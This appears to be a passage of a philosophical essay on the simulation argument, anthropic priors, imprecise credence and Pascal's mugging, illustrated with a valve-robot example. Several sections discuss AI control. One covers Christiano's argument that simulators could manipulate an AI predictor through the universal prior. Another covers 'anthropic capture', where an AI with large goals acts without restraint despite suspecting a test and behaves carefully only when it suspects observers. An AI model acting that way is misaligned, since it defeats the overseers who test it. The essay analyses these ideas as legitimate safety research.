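The 91% figure depends on treating the 10% as conditional on your being real. If you instead give simulations a 10% chance outright and share that 10% equally among the 101 people in each group, your chance of being simulated is 10% × 100/101, or just under 10%. Both calculations use the indifference principle in the same way.

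Each calculation has an awkward consequence. On the second, if you learned that you were real, you would have to cut your estimate that anyone runs simulations from 10% to about 0.1%, even though you had learned nothing new about computers. On Thomas's, you would go from thinking simulations 10% likely if you are real to thinking them 92% likely overall, just by reflecting on who you might be. He starts where he does because what we know about technology and human motives is evidence about the bottom level only if we are on it. That is a good reason, but it does not force someone with the other starting point to give it up. There does not seem to be a direct published reply to Thomas so far.

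Thomas finds a different objection the most interesting. We seem to know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Most simulated worlds would probably only look that way, because simulating a small inhabited part and faking the rest takes less computation. If the reference class is limited to people who live in a vast and mostly lifeless world, it contains few simulated people and the expected ratio drops, but dropping that condition ignores evidence that we are real. He tentatively suggests that our evidence may be only that the world *appears* vast and lifeless, or that the high expected ratio itself prevents us from knowing more than that. Someone who thinks we do know the size of the universe can reject the argument on that basis.

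### Finding simulations

Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if we believe our civilisation will one day run many simulations of its ancestors, we should believe that we are probably in one now. Bostrom has said something similar. Thomas argues that discovering a secret laboratory full of simulated worlds does not necessarily make it more likely that you are in a simulation yourself, although it is natural to infer that it would.

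Suppose a real world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain any simulations. Finding simulations in your own world is therefore strong evidence that you are not in one of the 10,000 worlds at the last level.

The effect on your odds depends on your starting point. The table gives the odds that you are simulated for each way of assigning the 10%, assuming that the only alternative is a single real world with no simulations and that every world has the same population.

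| Starting assumption | Before finding the laboratory | After |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of simulations if you are real | 1,010 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| A 10% chance of simulations outright | 1 to 9 | 100 to 1 |

The discovery lowers the odds by a factor of ten in the first row and raises them 900-fold in the second. The change depends on how much more likely a simulated person is to make the discovery than a real one, and you can't work that out from the number of simulations alone. You might also be wrong about what you have found. If all you can see is a room of computers, your evidence is that there *appear* to be simulations, and Thomas sees no reason why that appearance should be much more common inside a simulation than outside.

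### When a count is enough

The reasoning seems strongest in a case much smaller than Bostrom's. Suppose the maker of the valve robot runs its control program in 99 simulated drills for every real shift, and the robot cannot tell a drill from a shift. The copies all belong to one world, their number is finite, and the maker has recorded how many there are. Elga's principle then applies directly and gives the robot a 99% chance of being in a drill.

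Evidence can change that starting figure. If a smudge on the gauge glass turns up in half of real shifts but only one drill in a hundred, seeing it cuts the odds of being in a drill from 99:1 to about 2:1. Duration can matter too. If drills last five minutes and shifts last eight hours, and the robot can't tell how long it has been running, it should count minutes instead of runs. There are 495 minutes of drill for every 480 of real work, so its chance of being in a drill is about 51%.

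Bostrom's argument about humanity lacks most of these advantages. The formula is sound once corrected, and it shows that one can't expect civilisations to run huge numbers of ancestor simulations and also expect most people like us to be real. But f and N are guesses, the simulated people are not our duplicates, and the answer can range from 10% to 91% depending on how one spreads probability over worlds with different numbers of people. Someone can therefore accept the formula and still think it unlikely that they are simulated, without making any mistake that the argument exposes. That position is much harder for the robot to defend, provided that it can trust the log.

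## Priors, self-undermining evidence and imprecise credence

The valve robot can count its drills because its maker keeps a log, but nobody has a log of simulated worlds. Anyone estimating the probability that they live in one needs another basis for the estimate, or has to do without an exact figure.

### Averaging over models

Elon Musk has put the odds against our living in the unsimulated world at a billion to one. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects that such figures come from counting simulated worlds after assuming that somebody runs them. He gives the assumption its own probability by comparing two hypotheses:

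- H_P: no civilisation ever simulates conscious beings, because it can't or because it doesn't want to.
- H_S: at least one civilisation does.

Under H_S, a single unsimulated civilisation runs λ simulated worlds. A share p of these run λ worlds of their own, and so on down to a last level, since each level has only part of the computing power of the one above. If λ is 100, p is 0.1 and there are two simulated levels, the first has 100 worlds and ten of those run 100 more each. The number of simulated worlds, N, is then 1,100. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

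P(simulated) = P(H_S) × N / (N + 1)

Kipping sets P(H_S) at 1/2, so the probability of being simulated is 0.4995 in this example. It gets closer to 1/2 as N grows but never reaches it, because H_P, under which nobody is simulated, has probability 1/2, and under H_S there is still a small chance of being in the unsimulated civilisation.

The only evidence Kipping uses here is that you are a thinking being in some kind of world. That is certain under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves them at their starting split of 50-50. A different starting split gives a different ceiling.

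| Prior probability of H_S | P(simulated) if N = 10 | P(simulated) if N = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Kipping calls an even split the standard choice when there is no prior preference between models, though he concedes that it may give H_S too much weight, since H_S is the more complex model. But an even split depends on how one divides the possibilities. Kipping merges the first two of Bostrom's three claims into H_P. If each of the three claims had an equal share, the prior for H_S and the ceiling would both be 1/3. If one kept H_P whole and divided H_S into "few simulations" and "many simulations", equal shares would raise the ceiling to 2/3.

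The calculation also assumes that a hypothesis gets no extra weight for containing more observers. Some philosophers think its weight should increase in proportion to the number of observers in your position. On that view, if all the worlds have equal populations, H_S gets 1,101 times the weight of H_P, and the odds that you are simulated are 550 to 1. Thomas's method gives the same odds if the 50% is conditional on your being real. So the 50% ceiling depends on these two choices as well as on Bayesian reasoning, though Kipping suggests that it follows from Bayesian reasoning alone.

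Kipping repeats the calculation with the added evidence that our world has not produced any simulations. With λ = 100 the result is 0.497, so the evidence hardly changes it. The evidence is also doubtful, because his model requires a world that *never* produces simulations, and we can observe only that ours hasn't yet. If we did start running such simulations, H_P would be false. In the example, only 11 worlds run simulations and ten of those are themselves simulated, so our chance of being simulated would rise to 91%.

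### Priors by simplicity

Kipping's remark about complexity suggests a less arbitrary way to set the starting probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a *universal prior* in the 1960s. Suppose you write a computer program by tossing a coin for every bit. A particular program that is n bits long comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves its weight. The universal prior of a string of observations x adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce it:

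M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over the shortest programs p whose output begins with x

Short programs dominate the sum, which makes the prior a formal version of Occam's razor. Applying the prior to an observer requires a program with two parts, one that generates a universe from its laws and one that finds the observer in that universe and reads off what the observer experiences. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed judging a theory by the combined length of the two parts.

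Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses this to replace simple counting. Simulators live in the real universe, so the program for a simulated mind contains the same laws of physics as the program for a real one. The difference lies in the second part, because extracting a mind from a processor may take more or fewer bits than extracting one from a brain. The odds become

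P(simulated) / P(real) ≈ (number simulated × average weight of each) / (number real × average weight of each)

Suppose there are 1,100 simulated minds for every real one. If a simulated mind takes 10 more bits to extract, each counts for 1/1,024 as much as a real mind, and the odds fall from 1,100 to 1 to about even. With 20 extra bits, they fall to about 1 to 1,000. If a processor is tidier than a brain, so that a simulated mind takes 10 fewer bits, they rise to more than a million to one. Leuenberger sees no reason to expect the two weights to be similar, and therefore calls Bostrom's three-way choice a false one. But nobody has measured either weight, so using the formula requires guessing program lengths as well as the numbers of minds.

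One earlier estimate put the probability of being simulated at 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ by counting the full complexity of the simulators against the hypothesis. Leuenberger rejects this estimate outright. The natural reason is that a short set of laws can produce complicated simulators along with everything else, so a program doesn't have to describe them separately.

The universal prior also depends on the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be longer in another, by up to the length of a translator between them. Enough data outweighs this difference unless two hypotheses predict the same observations. In that case, if switching languages changes the gap between their program lengths by 20 bits, their relative weight changes about a millionfold, and no data can correct it. The method therefore helps least with perfect simulations, where an agent most needs a prior. Also, no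 computer can calculate the universal prior exactly.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that simulators could gain weight in the universal prior deliberately. Suppose an AI system uses the prior to predict what its camera will record next, and its owners base important decisions on the predictions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs generate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is very simple and still produces rich behaviour.
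2. Some of those universes contain agents with preferences.
3. These agents work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior. They pick a place in their own universe that a short program could read, and write there a copy of the camera's record up to now, followed by whatever continuation suits them.
4. The program "generate this universe and read that place" now fits all the camera's data. If it is shorter than the program that describes our own universe and finds the camera in it, the predictor will trust it more.

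Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument that many programs will contain agents who want to influence the prior and can do so effectively.

The argument depends on program lengths that nobody knows, but hypothetical ones show where it could fail. Suppose the laws of either universe take 300 bits to describe. The honest program uses another 200 to locate the camera in our universe, for a total of 500. The agents have chosen a place that takes only 50 bits to describe, but because they want to mislead many predictors, singling out the message meant for this camera takes another 100. Their program totals 450 bits, so it has 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the honest one. If singling out the message took 200 bits, their program would total 550, and the honest program would have 2⁵⁰ times the weight of theirs.

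One objection is that the honest program could also find the camera by its importance instead of its position. Defenders answer that "important" takes many bits to define, whereas agents in the other universe can judge importance for themselves. A comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests that these agents might sample civilisations, note which inputs those civilisations feed to such predictors, and favour the targets that are most probable and most worth corrupting.

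That would take an enormous amount of computing, and critics doubt that a small share of influence over strangers' beliefs would justify it. The universal prior ignores running time, so the agents' program loses no weight for the computation it needs. A prior that penalized programs by one bit for each doubling of running time would penalize a program about 20 bits more than a rival that needed a millionth of the computation.

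*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another doubt: the argument depends on a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control its output. Agents couldn't influence the output if doing so required running the whole calculation. One reply in the discussion is that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible for practical approximations, but doesn't establish one for the prior itself.

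*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes an initial view that this was not an attack, because if the best available prior gives serious weight to simulators controlling what comes next, then so should we. It then gives some ground, partly because the universal prior has no bias towards being computed by an agent. The initial view still counts against anyone who accepts the prior but calls its predictions mistaken. The designers can consistently reject both, but then they need some other reason for their choice of prior.

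According to *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior, and a more general argument can replace it. The general worry would apply to any predictor that takes seriously the possibility that someone with an interest in its answers is simulating it. For the valve robot, the question would be whether somebody staged the drill to influence what it does.

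### Evidence that the hypothesis puts in doubt

All these estimates use what we know about computers, brains and physics, and if we are simulated, we learned it inside the simulation. Kipping uses this point to defend the simulation hypothesis against physicists who have argued that no computer could simulate quantum systems on the scale required. Our physics, he replies, may be local to the simulation and place no limits on the world running it. But the same reasoning would stop us from counting our fast computers as evidence for the hypothesis.

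The physicist Sean Carroll has made the best-known argument of this form, about Boltzmann brains. Suppose a cosmological theory implies that nearly all observers with your memories are brains that formed by chance. If you accept the theory, you should think you are probably one of them. Your memories of telescopes and published measurements would then have no connection with the universe, and you would lose your reason for accepting the theory. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*, because nobody can believe one and also have good grounds for it. He concludes that it makes no sense to give such a theory much credence, though he doesn't claim this proves you are an ordinary observer. Crawford's comparison of Boltzmann brains with simulated people raises the question of whether the simulation hypothesis is also cognitively unstable.

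The simulation hypothesis undermines its own evidence less than the Boltzmann brain hypothesis does. A Boltzmann brain's memories are random, but people who simulate their own past will try to copy it. If their history contained fast computers, the simulation probably will too, so a simulated person's evidence about computers is still connected to the world where the simulation runs.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that Bostrom's simulation argument relies on our evidence in an oddly selective way. It assumes that we have good evidence about the limits of computing but lack good evidence that we are made of flesh and blood. People in a faithful ancestor simulation would be in this position, because the simulation would show them accurately how computers work while misleading them about their bodies. But this justifies the selective reliance only if we already assume that any simulation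 we are in is of that kind.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the unsimulated world allows simulated minds, and that if it does, there are ten simulated worlds and one real one. By Kipping's formula, the prior probability of being simulated is then 45%. The evidence is that powerful computers seem possible. This evidence appears in a real world with probability 0.9 if simulated minds are possible and 0.1 if they aren't, and in a simulated world with probability e.

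- If simulators copy their history faithfully and e is 0.9, the evidence raises the chance of being simulated to 82%.
- If they usually leave such computers out and e is 0.1, the evidence lowers the chance to 33%.
- If e is 1/6, the evidence makes no difference.

All three results are coherent, so the hypothesis doesn't refute itself. But an observer needs a value for e before the evidence can count for or against the hypothesis, and everything they know about simulators' habits comes from inside one world.

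Thomas avoids part of this difficulty by first supposing that you are real, which also works well for the valve robot. Suppose the log shows 99 drills for each real shift, and that it is always accurate in a real shift but may be a prop in a drill. The robot can't conclude that it is on a real shift by distrusting the log, because the log is false only in drills. If it is on a real shift, the log is true and there are 99 drills in which a copy sees the same thing. Doubting the log helps the robot only if the log might also be wrong in real shifts.

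### Whether an undeceived agent has better evidence

All this assumes that a deceived agent and an undeceived one have the same evidence. *Externalists* about evidence deny this. On the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, which Weatherson uses against Elga, your evidence is what you know. Someone who sees their own hands knows that they have hands, but a brain in a vat with the same experiences doesn't know this, because it has no hands. The person's evidence therefore rules out being a brain in a vat, however many such brains there are. John Campbell goes further and holds that even the experiences differ. On his view, two prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups have different experiences because they are seeing different cups.

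Weatherson doesn't think this refutes Elga, who would reject both views, but he thinks it limits who can accept Elga's principle. He also points out that Al, who woke up not knowing whether he was the original or the duplicate, may not know whether externalism is true. If it is, and Al is the original, his memories may give him reason to become more confident that he is. If he can't tell whether they do, he doesn't know whether, or in which direction, his beliefs should change.

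Externalism gives a designer little to implement, even if it is right about which agents are justified. A robot on a real shift and its copy in a drill run the same program on the same inputs. If the program contains the rule "trust the gauge when you can see that the valve is safe", both will believe that they can see that it is safe. An externalist may say that the robot on the real shift followed the rule and the one in the drill only seemed to. But the designer has to choose one program for both, and whether trusting the gauge is a good policy depends on how often the robots that trust it are wrong.

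### Symmetry without an exact number

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson proposes that Al should have no exact probability for being the original. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Weatherson considers reaching such a position an achievement, and he objects that an indifference principle treats ignorance as enough to get there. He thinks this violates the saying "garbage in, garbage out", since it derives a guide to action from ignorance.

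Treating Al and his duplicate alike requires only that both get the same range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or 0 to 1. It doesn't require assigning each a probability of exactly 1/2.

Weatherson uses the same idea to answer Elga's argument from the coin, which had a 10% chance of heads. In the variant where only one person wakes, that person learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga says that he should keep his probability for heads at 10%. Weatherson compares him with Jane, who knows that Mack chose a horse by rolling a fair die but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears a party next door, she learns that Mack won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her probability that the die landed on 2 was exactly 1/6, but it now becomes as vague as her probability that horse 2 won. Likewise, if Al's probability of being the original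 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, waking up spreads his probability for heads from exactly 0.1 to a range of about 0.03 to 0.31. This is dilation again, and anyone who finds dilation absurd will prefer Elga's answer.

Weatherson also argues that indifference breaks down when there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and numbers them from 0. Indifference gives every number the same probability, which must be 0 because any larger value would add up to more than 1, but Morgan is certain to have some number. Dr. Evil also makes everyone immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and gives each of them a second number, which counts the wipes. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many values of the second are as small, so Morgan should be certain that the second is larger. If she starts from the second number, the same reasoning makes her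 certain that the first is at least as large. Sets of probabilities avoid this contradiction by leaving the answer vague. The robot with a finite log doesn't face the problem directly, although Weatherson gives another case where the mere possibility of infinitely many duplicates, with probability 0, is enough to cause trouble.

### How wide the set should be

Symmetry doesn't determine the width of the set, and a wide set can be insensitive to information that seems to matter. Suppose the robot with 99 drills and one real shift has a set of 100 members, each of which gives a different copy a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the others. This set treats all the copies alike, as Weatherson requires. The probability of being on the real shift then ranges from about 0.005 to 0.5. With 999 drills, the upper bound would still be 0.5, so a robot that relied only on that bound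 would learn nothing from the extra 900 drills.

Someone who thinks the count should matter can take this as an argument for indifference. The robot's maker can instead number the hundred runs and draw lots to decide which one controls the real valve. Whatever number the robot's own run has, the chance that the lot fell on it is 1 in 100. Every member of the set assigns that probability, even if the members differ completely on which run this is. The lottery turns Knightian uncertainty into risk without appealing to indifference, provided that nothing the robot sees depends on the draw. Nobody can hold such a lottery for the simulation hypothesis about humanity.

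Where there is no lottery, the width of the robot's set of credences determines how fast it can learn. The smudge on the gauge glass is 50 times as common in real shifts as in drills. The table shows how seeing it changes sets of different widths when every member updates by Bayes' rule, as Weatherson's 2005 proposal requires.

| Range for "this is a drill" before the smudge | Range after it |
|---|---|
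| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.005 to 0.07 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.0002 to 0.66 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row shows belief inertia again, which only conclusive evidence can overcome. If the robot saw something that could never happen in a drill, every member that had assigned a drill a probability below 1 would now assign it 0. The update would be undefined for the member that had assigned it 1, so the robot would have to discard that member.

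Weatherson's suggestion that the range might be "even [0, 1]" is too permissive for an agent that has to learn from imperfect clues. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 respects the symmetry and still changes in response to the smudge, but its endpoints have to be defended on grounds other than symmetry.

### Learning to trust a sense

A more radical option, motivated by a dispute about perception, is to change how the agent learns. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, describe *dogmatism*, the view that you can become justified in believing something because it looks that way, without already having reason to think your eyes are reliable. Stewart Cohen and Roger White argue that this view conflicts with probability theory.

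The valve example shows why. Let D be the claim "the gauge reads 'safe' and the valve is dangerous". With s = 0.05, D has a probability of 0.0145 before the reading and 0.0166 afterwards. It could not have fallen, because D implies that the gauge will read "safe", and a hypothesis never becomes less probable when something it implies turns out to be true. The robot's confidence that the reading isn't misleading therefore can't come from the reading, and must have been at least as high beforehand.

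The same holds for a brain in a vat that would have exactly your experiences. Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, concludes that if we know from evidence that we aren't brains in vats, then some learning from evidence doesn't follow Bayes' rule. One can also accept the calculation and say that some trust in the senses comes before any evidence. The robot works this way, since its designers gave it a value for s.

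Other replies change the account of belief or the logic. *On having no reason* uses Knight's distinction to argue that evidence can give you a reason without raising a probability. Someone new to a card game might divide their confidence equally for lack of anything better, then learn the rules and find that the odds justify the same probabilities. Jehle and Weatherson point out that the problematic result fails if classical logic is replaced with intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false.

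Miller counts Weatherson among those who would revise orthodox Bayesianism instead. In 2007, Weatherson sketched a model in which an agent can learn from experience what its experiences are evidence for. The agent starts with a set of probability functions that disagree about how appearances bear on the world. When it has an experience, it may discard some of these functions as well as updating the rest.

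In the valve example, this would let a reading reduce the robot's suspicion. If s ranges from 0.01 to 0.8, the probability of D ranges from 0.011 to 0.082 before the reading. Suppose that on seeing "safe" the robot discards every value of s above 0.2 and updates the others by Bayes' rule. The highest probability of D falls to 0.031, even though D has become more probable for every remaining value of s. A robot that started with s ranging from 0 to 1 could also learn this way.

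It is hard to justify discarding those values, because they predicted the reading better than the values the robot keeps. A gauge with a 0.8 chance of being stuck reads "safe" 97% of the time, while the surviving values gave that reading a probability of at most 89%. The rule for discarding values therefore has to come from outside the data, as a prior does, and the designers have to choose it before the robot takes a reading. A robot whose gauge is stuck would also see "safe", and the rule would make it discard the values of s that gave the fault the highest probability.

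## Choosing when a simulation cannot be ruled out

An agent that can't justify a probability for being simulated still has to act, and sometimes it can do so without one. Let p be the probability that its surroundings are real, and suppose that in a simulation every action is worth the same amount, k. The difference between two actions is then

EU(a) − EU(b) = p × [U(a, real) − U(b, real)]

because the k terms cancel. As long as p is above 0, whichever action is better in the real world is better overall. The agent should therefore act as if its surroundings were real, whatever it makes of the attempts to estimate p by counting observers.

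Suppose the valve robot is 99% confident that it is in a drill where nothing it does has any value. After a "safe" reading with s = 0.05, opening beats calling by 6.2 on a real shift and so by 0.062 overall, and the robot opens. The robot has to judge the danger assuming the shift is real. If every drill scripted a "safe" reading from a dangerous valve, the overall probability of danger would be about 0.99, but the robot should still use 0.017, the probability of danger after a "safe" reading on a real shift.

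The result holds only if the simulated payoffs are equal or nearly equal. If opening the valve in a drill wears out a part worth 0.1, the expected loss is 0.099, which is more than 0.062, so the robot should call.

### A gain if simulated, a loss if real

Now suppose the robot could skip a slow safety routine. Compared with doing the routine, skipping it gains G in a drill and loses L on a real shift. Expected utility favours skipping only if (1 − p)G > pL, which rearranges to

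p < G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 999, the threshold is 0.001, so the robot must be more than 99.9% sure that it is in a drill before it skips. If the maker runs n drills for each real shift and the robot can't tell them apart, p is 1/(n + 1), and skipping is the better choice only if n is above L/G, or 999. A log of 99 drills per real shift gives a p of 0.01, which is ten times the threshold. If the robot instead starts at even odds and sees a glitch that is 100 times as common in staged surroundings, p is still about 0.01.

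Underestimating p can also be worse than overestimating it. A robot that skips the routine when p is really 0.01 loses 9 on average, while one that does the routine when it is certainly in a drill loses only 1.

A maximin robot with a set of values for p refuses to skip if any of them is above 0.001, provided that doing the routine is worth 0 in both cases. Otherwise its choice can reverse, because maximin compares total payoffs, not differences. Suppose doing the routine is worth 1,000 on a real shift and 0 in a drill, so that skipping is worth 1 in each. If p can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 for doing the routine and 1 for skipping it, so the robot skips, risking 999 to gain 1. A robot that minimised its largest possible regret would do the routine, because that regret is 1 for doing the routine and 999 for skipping it.

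Maximin can also undo the drop-out result. If k is lower than every real payoff and the set includes p = 0, every action has the same worst case, k, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. Requiring p to be at least some small positive number restores the ranking.

Under Simon's satisficing, every possible outcome has to be satisfactory. If a loss of 999 isn't satisfactory, the robot does the routine however small p is, as long as it hasn't ruled out a real shift. This wastes a little effort in drills, but it means the drills show how the robot will behave at work. Under robust satisficing, the choice depends on the required expected gain. If the best estimate of p is 0.0001 and the required gain is 0, the robot does the routine, because that meets the requirement whatever p is. If the required gain is 0.5, the robot skips the routine, because only skipping can meet the requirement,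 and it does so for values of p up to 0.0005.

### Simulators who reward and punish

Both calculations assume that little is at stake in a simulation. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson considers what follows if simulators respond to what people do. He reasons by expected utility, so a simulation matters to your choice only if your actions have different consequences there and you care about the difference.

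Hanson's main example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, run for one night so that a visitor from the future can attend. The simulation covers the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it, and it may end early if the visitor gets bored or leaves. A simulated partygoer who wants to go on living should therefore keep the visitor entertained. The partygoer has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation lasts only one night and does not include Ethiopia.

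Nobody knows anything so specific, so Hanson reasons by analogy with the simulations people make now and why they make them. Most simulations probably don't run through all of history, so he advises living more for today. Many of the people in them may be crude fillers, like extras in a film, so he advises caring somewhat less about strangers. Simulators may prefer dramatic events and play famous characters themselves. If so, it helps to be entertaining and to keep famous people happy. If they like to play God and judge people morally, it helps to live a life they would praise.

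Bostrom disagreed at the time. New Scientist (2002) reported his view that we should act normally and that anyone who changed their life because they might be in a simulation would be "a mad loony".

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, however, Bostrom suggested a use for the same reasoning in controlling an advanced AI. The EA Forum defines this method, *anthropic capture*, as one in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Let R be what the simulators would give it for restraint, and B what it could gain by acting without restraint in a real world. Restraint pays if

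(1 − p)R > pB

Exchanging the roles in the earlier inequality shows how the method can fail. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that a system with insatiable goals may think it is probably simulated and still act as if it weren't, because it could achieve so much more in a real world. Suppose p is 0.01, R is 1,000 and B is 1,000,000. Restraint is then worth 990 and acting freely is worth 10,000, so the AI doesn't hold back even though it is 99% sure it is in a simulation. If B were only 10,000 because its goals could use no more, acting freely would be worth 100 and it would hold back. The method therefore works best on an AI with modest ambitions, which is probably less dangerous anyway.

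*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) tries to avoid this by enlarging the penalty. It proposes an engineered worldview, "Simulation Theology", in which an overseer runs the world to train humanity and may end the run if an AI harms people. The overseer sees every plan, so deception gains nothing. It may tolerate some harm, but the AI can't tell how much, and would lose a great deal if the run ended. The paper concludes that even moderate credence in this worldview can make caution the only rational choice. It adds that the AI would have no reason to resist people shutting it down, since the run would continue without it.

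That last point is an advantage over a threat aimed at the AI alone. But the approach works only if the AI accepts a particular explanation of what the simulation is for. An AI that believed the overseer wanted to see what it would do unprompted, or that the overseer had no interest in humans, could use the same mathematics to reach a different conclusion.

### Whether opposite guesses cancel

Hal Finney, an early reader, counted 21 ifs in Hanson's essay and told him it was "a bit 'iffy'". He added that such speculations depend on the wishes of whoever runs the simulation. Mark Walker raised an opposing case with Hanson. If the experimenters want subjects who are unaware of the simulation, we ought to act as if we were not in one.

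Let r₊ be the probability, given a simulation, that the simulators reward an action, and r₋ the probability that they punish it, with V as the size of either response. The action's expected value then changes by

(1 − p)(r₊ − r₋)V

If the two probabilities are equal, the term is 0 and the agent again considers only the real world. Hanson accepts the general point and claims implications only where the possible simulations, on average, push a decision in the same direction.

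r₊ and r₋ have to balance very closely when V is large. With p = 0.5 and V = 1,000,000, a difference of 0.01 between them is worth 5,000, far more than the valve robot's ordinary payoffs. A robot that has no idea which way the simulators lean also doesn't know that the two probabilities are equal. If it admits every difference from −0.01 to 0.01 and uses maximin, it avoids whichever action it thinks the simulators might respond to, so it calls if that action is opening and opens if that action is calling.

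An AI sometimes has evidence about its simulators. A company that stages tests of its own AI usually wants to see safe behaviour, and may retrain or withdraw a model that does harm. An AI that suspects such a test therefore has good reason to think r₊ is higher than r₋ for careful actions. It has no comparable evidence about beings who simulate the whole of human history.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that we have prudential as well as moral reason to respect the norms of a "cosmic host", the set of powerful entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, including any simulators. He guesses that the host would want us to build superintelligence eventually, but the timing could affect what the superintelligence is like, and he finds it very unclear whether the host would prefer earlier or later development for that reason. He also notes that a simulator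 may be unable to intervene if the simulation's purpose requires it not to. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that his assumptions about what advanced civilisations want need better support. This seems fair, since the prudential argument requires us to know at least whether the host would favour or oppose an action.

### Pascal's mugging

A large enough V can dominate the decision however unlikely it is. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, describes an unarmed mugger who asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. He gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping any promise, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one.

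Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In the version discussed on the forum LessWrong, the mugger threatens to simulate people and torture them. The valve robot could face a similar problem if it received a message that claimed to come from whoever runs its simulation and offered a vast reward for opening the valve.

Pascal's utility function is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how many happy days an outcome can be worth to him. The most direct remedy is to cap it. If no outcome can be worth more than a million days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But an agent close to its cap hardly cares about further improvements, however large, and somebody has to choose the cap.

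Another remedy is to let the probability fall as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal reasons like this at first, when he gives a return of 20,000 livres a much lower chance than a return of 100. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to see how far this gets him. Their Pascal gives a promise of x days the probability

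1 / [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had expected a promise of x days with probability 1/2ˣ, so the two factors cancel, and the expected value becomes a sum of infinitely many terms that approach a millionth. It has no limit, and giving the story about the colleagues a tiny probability doesn't help. A probability that falls exponentially would make the sum finite again, but Pascal admits that his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet.

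Hanson proposed a more principled reason for the probability to fall. If a billion people's fates depend on one person's choice, hardly anyone can be in that person's position, so you should doubt that you are. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could lead an agent to dismiss such a situation despite good evidence for it. The penalty also fits threats to many people better than a promise of many days to one person.

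A cruder remedy is to treat every sufficiently small probability as 0. Hiller and Hasan reject this because one can divide any risk into pieces small enough to count as 0. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any of quadrillions of instants, each with a negligible probability, but Pascal would still be wise to step back.

Their own answer is that Pascal has considered only one side of the choice. Another stranger in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days precisely because he *kept* his wallet, and he has no reason to think this less likely. If every remote possibility that favours paying has an equally likely counterpart that favours refusing, the two cancel out. Possibilities without a counterpart still count, so Pascal should step back, which lowers the total chance of a blow. Hiller and Hasan add that somebody with magical powers would hardly need a wallet, so the request is evidence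 against the powers. If it makes them a thousand times less likely, the offer is worth only a tenth of a day in expectation. The mugger could restore the offer's value by promising more, though, so their answer depends mainly on the matching argument.

I find the matching argument convincing against a bare promise from a stranger. But it treats two unknown totals as equal because nothing favours either, and Weatherson objects to that step in the indifference principle. The argument also fails when some evidence favours one side. If the message to the valve robot correctly predicted the next ten gauge readings, the robot could no longer assume that a reward for ignoring the message was just as likely.

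Some remedies for Pascal's mugging depend on planning ahead. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him avoid later muggings. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent committed to ignoring all blackmail escapes the version with a threat, but not Bostrom's version, because offering a reward isn't blackmail.

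The stakes can also be vast if our world is real. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, constructs a mugging from realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future. If a real future could contain a million billion lives, a one-in-a-million chance that our world is real still leaves a billion lives in expectation, which can outweigh everything at stake in a short simulation. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that simulation arguments cast doubt on the picture of ourselves as living early in a civilisation that will fill the accessible universe. He also asks whether effects on the level of reality that is simulating us should count. If they do, even a short simulation could have large stakes.

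### One policy for every indistinguishable situation

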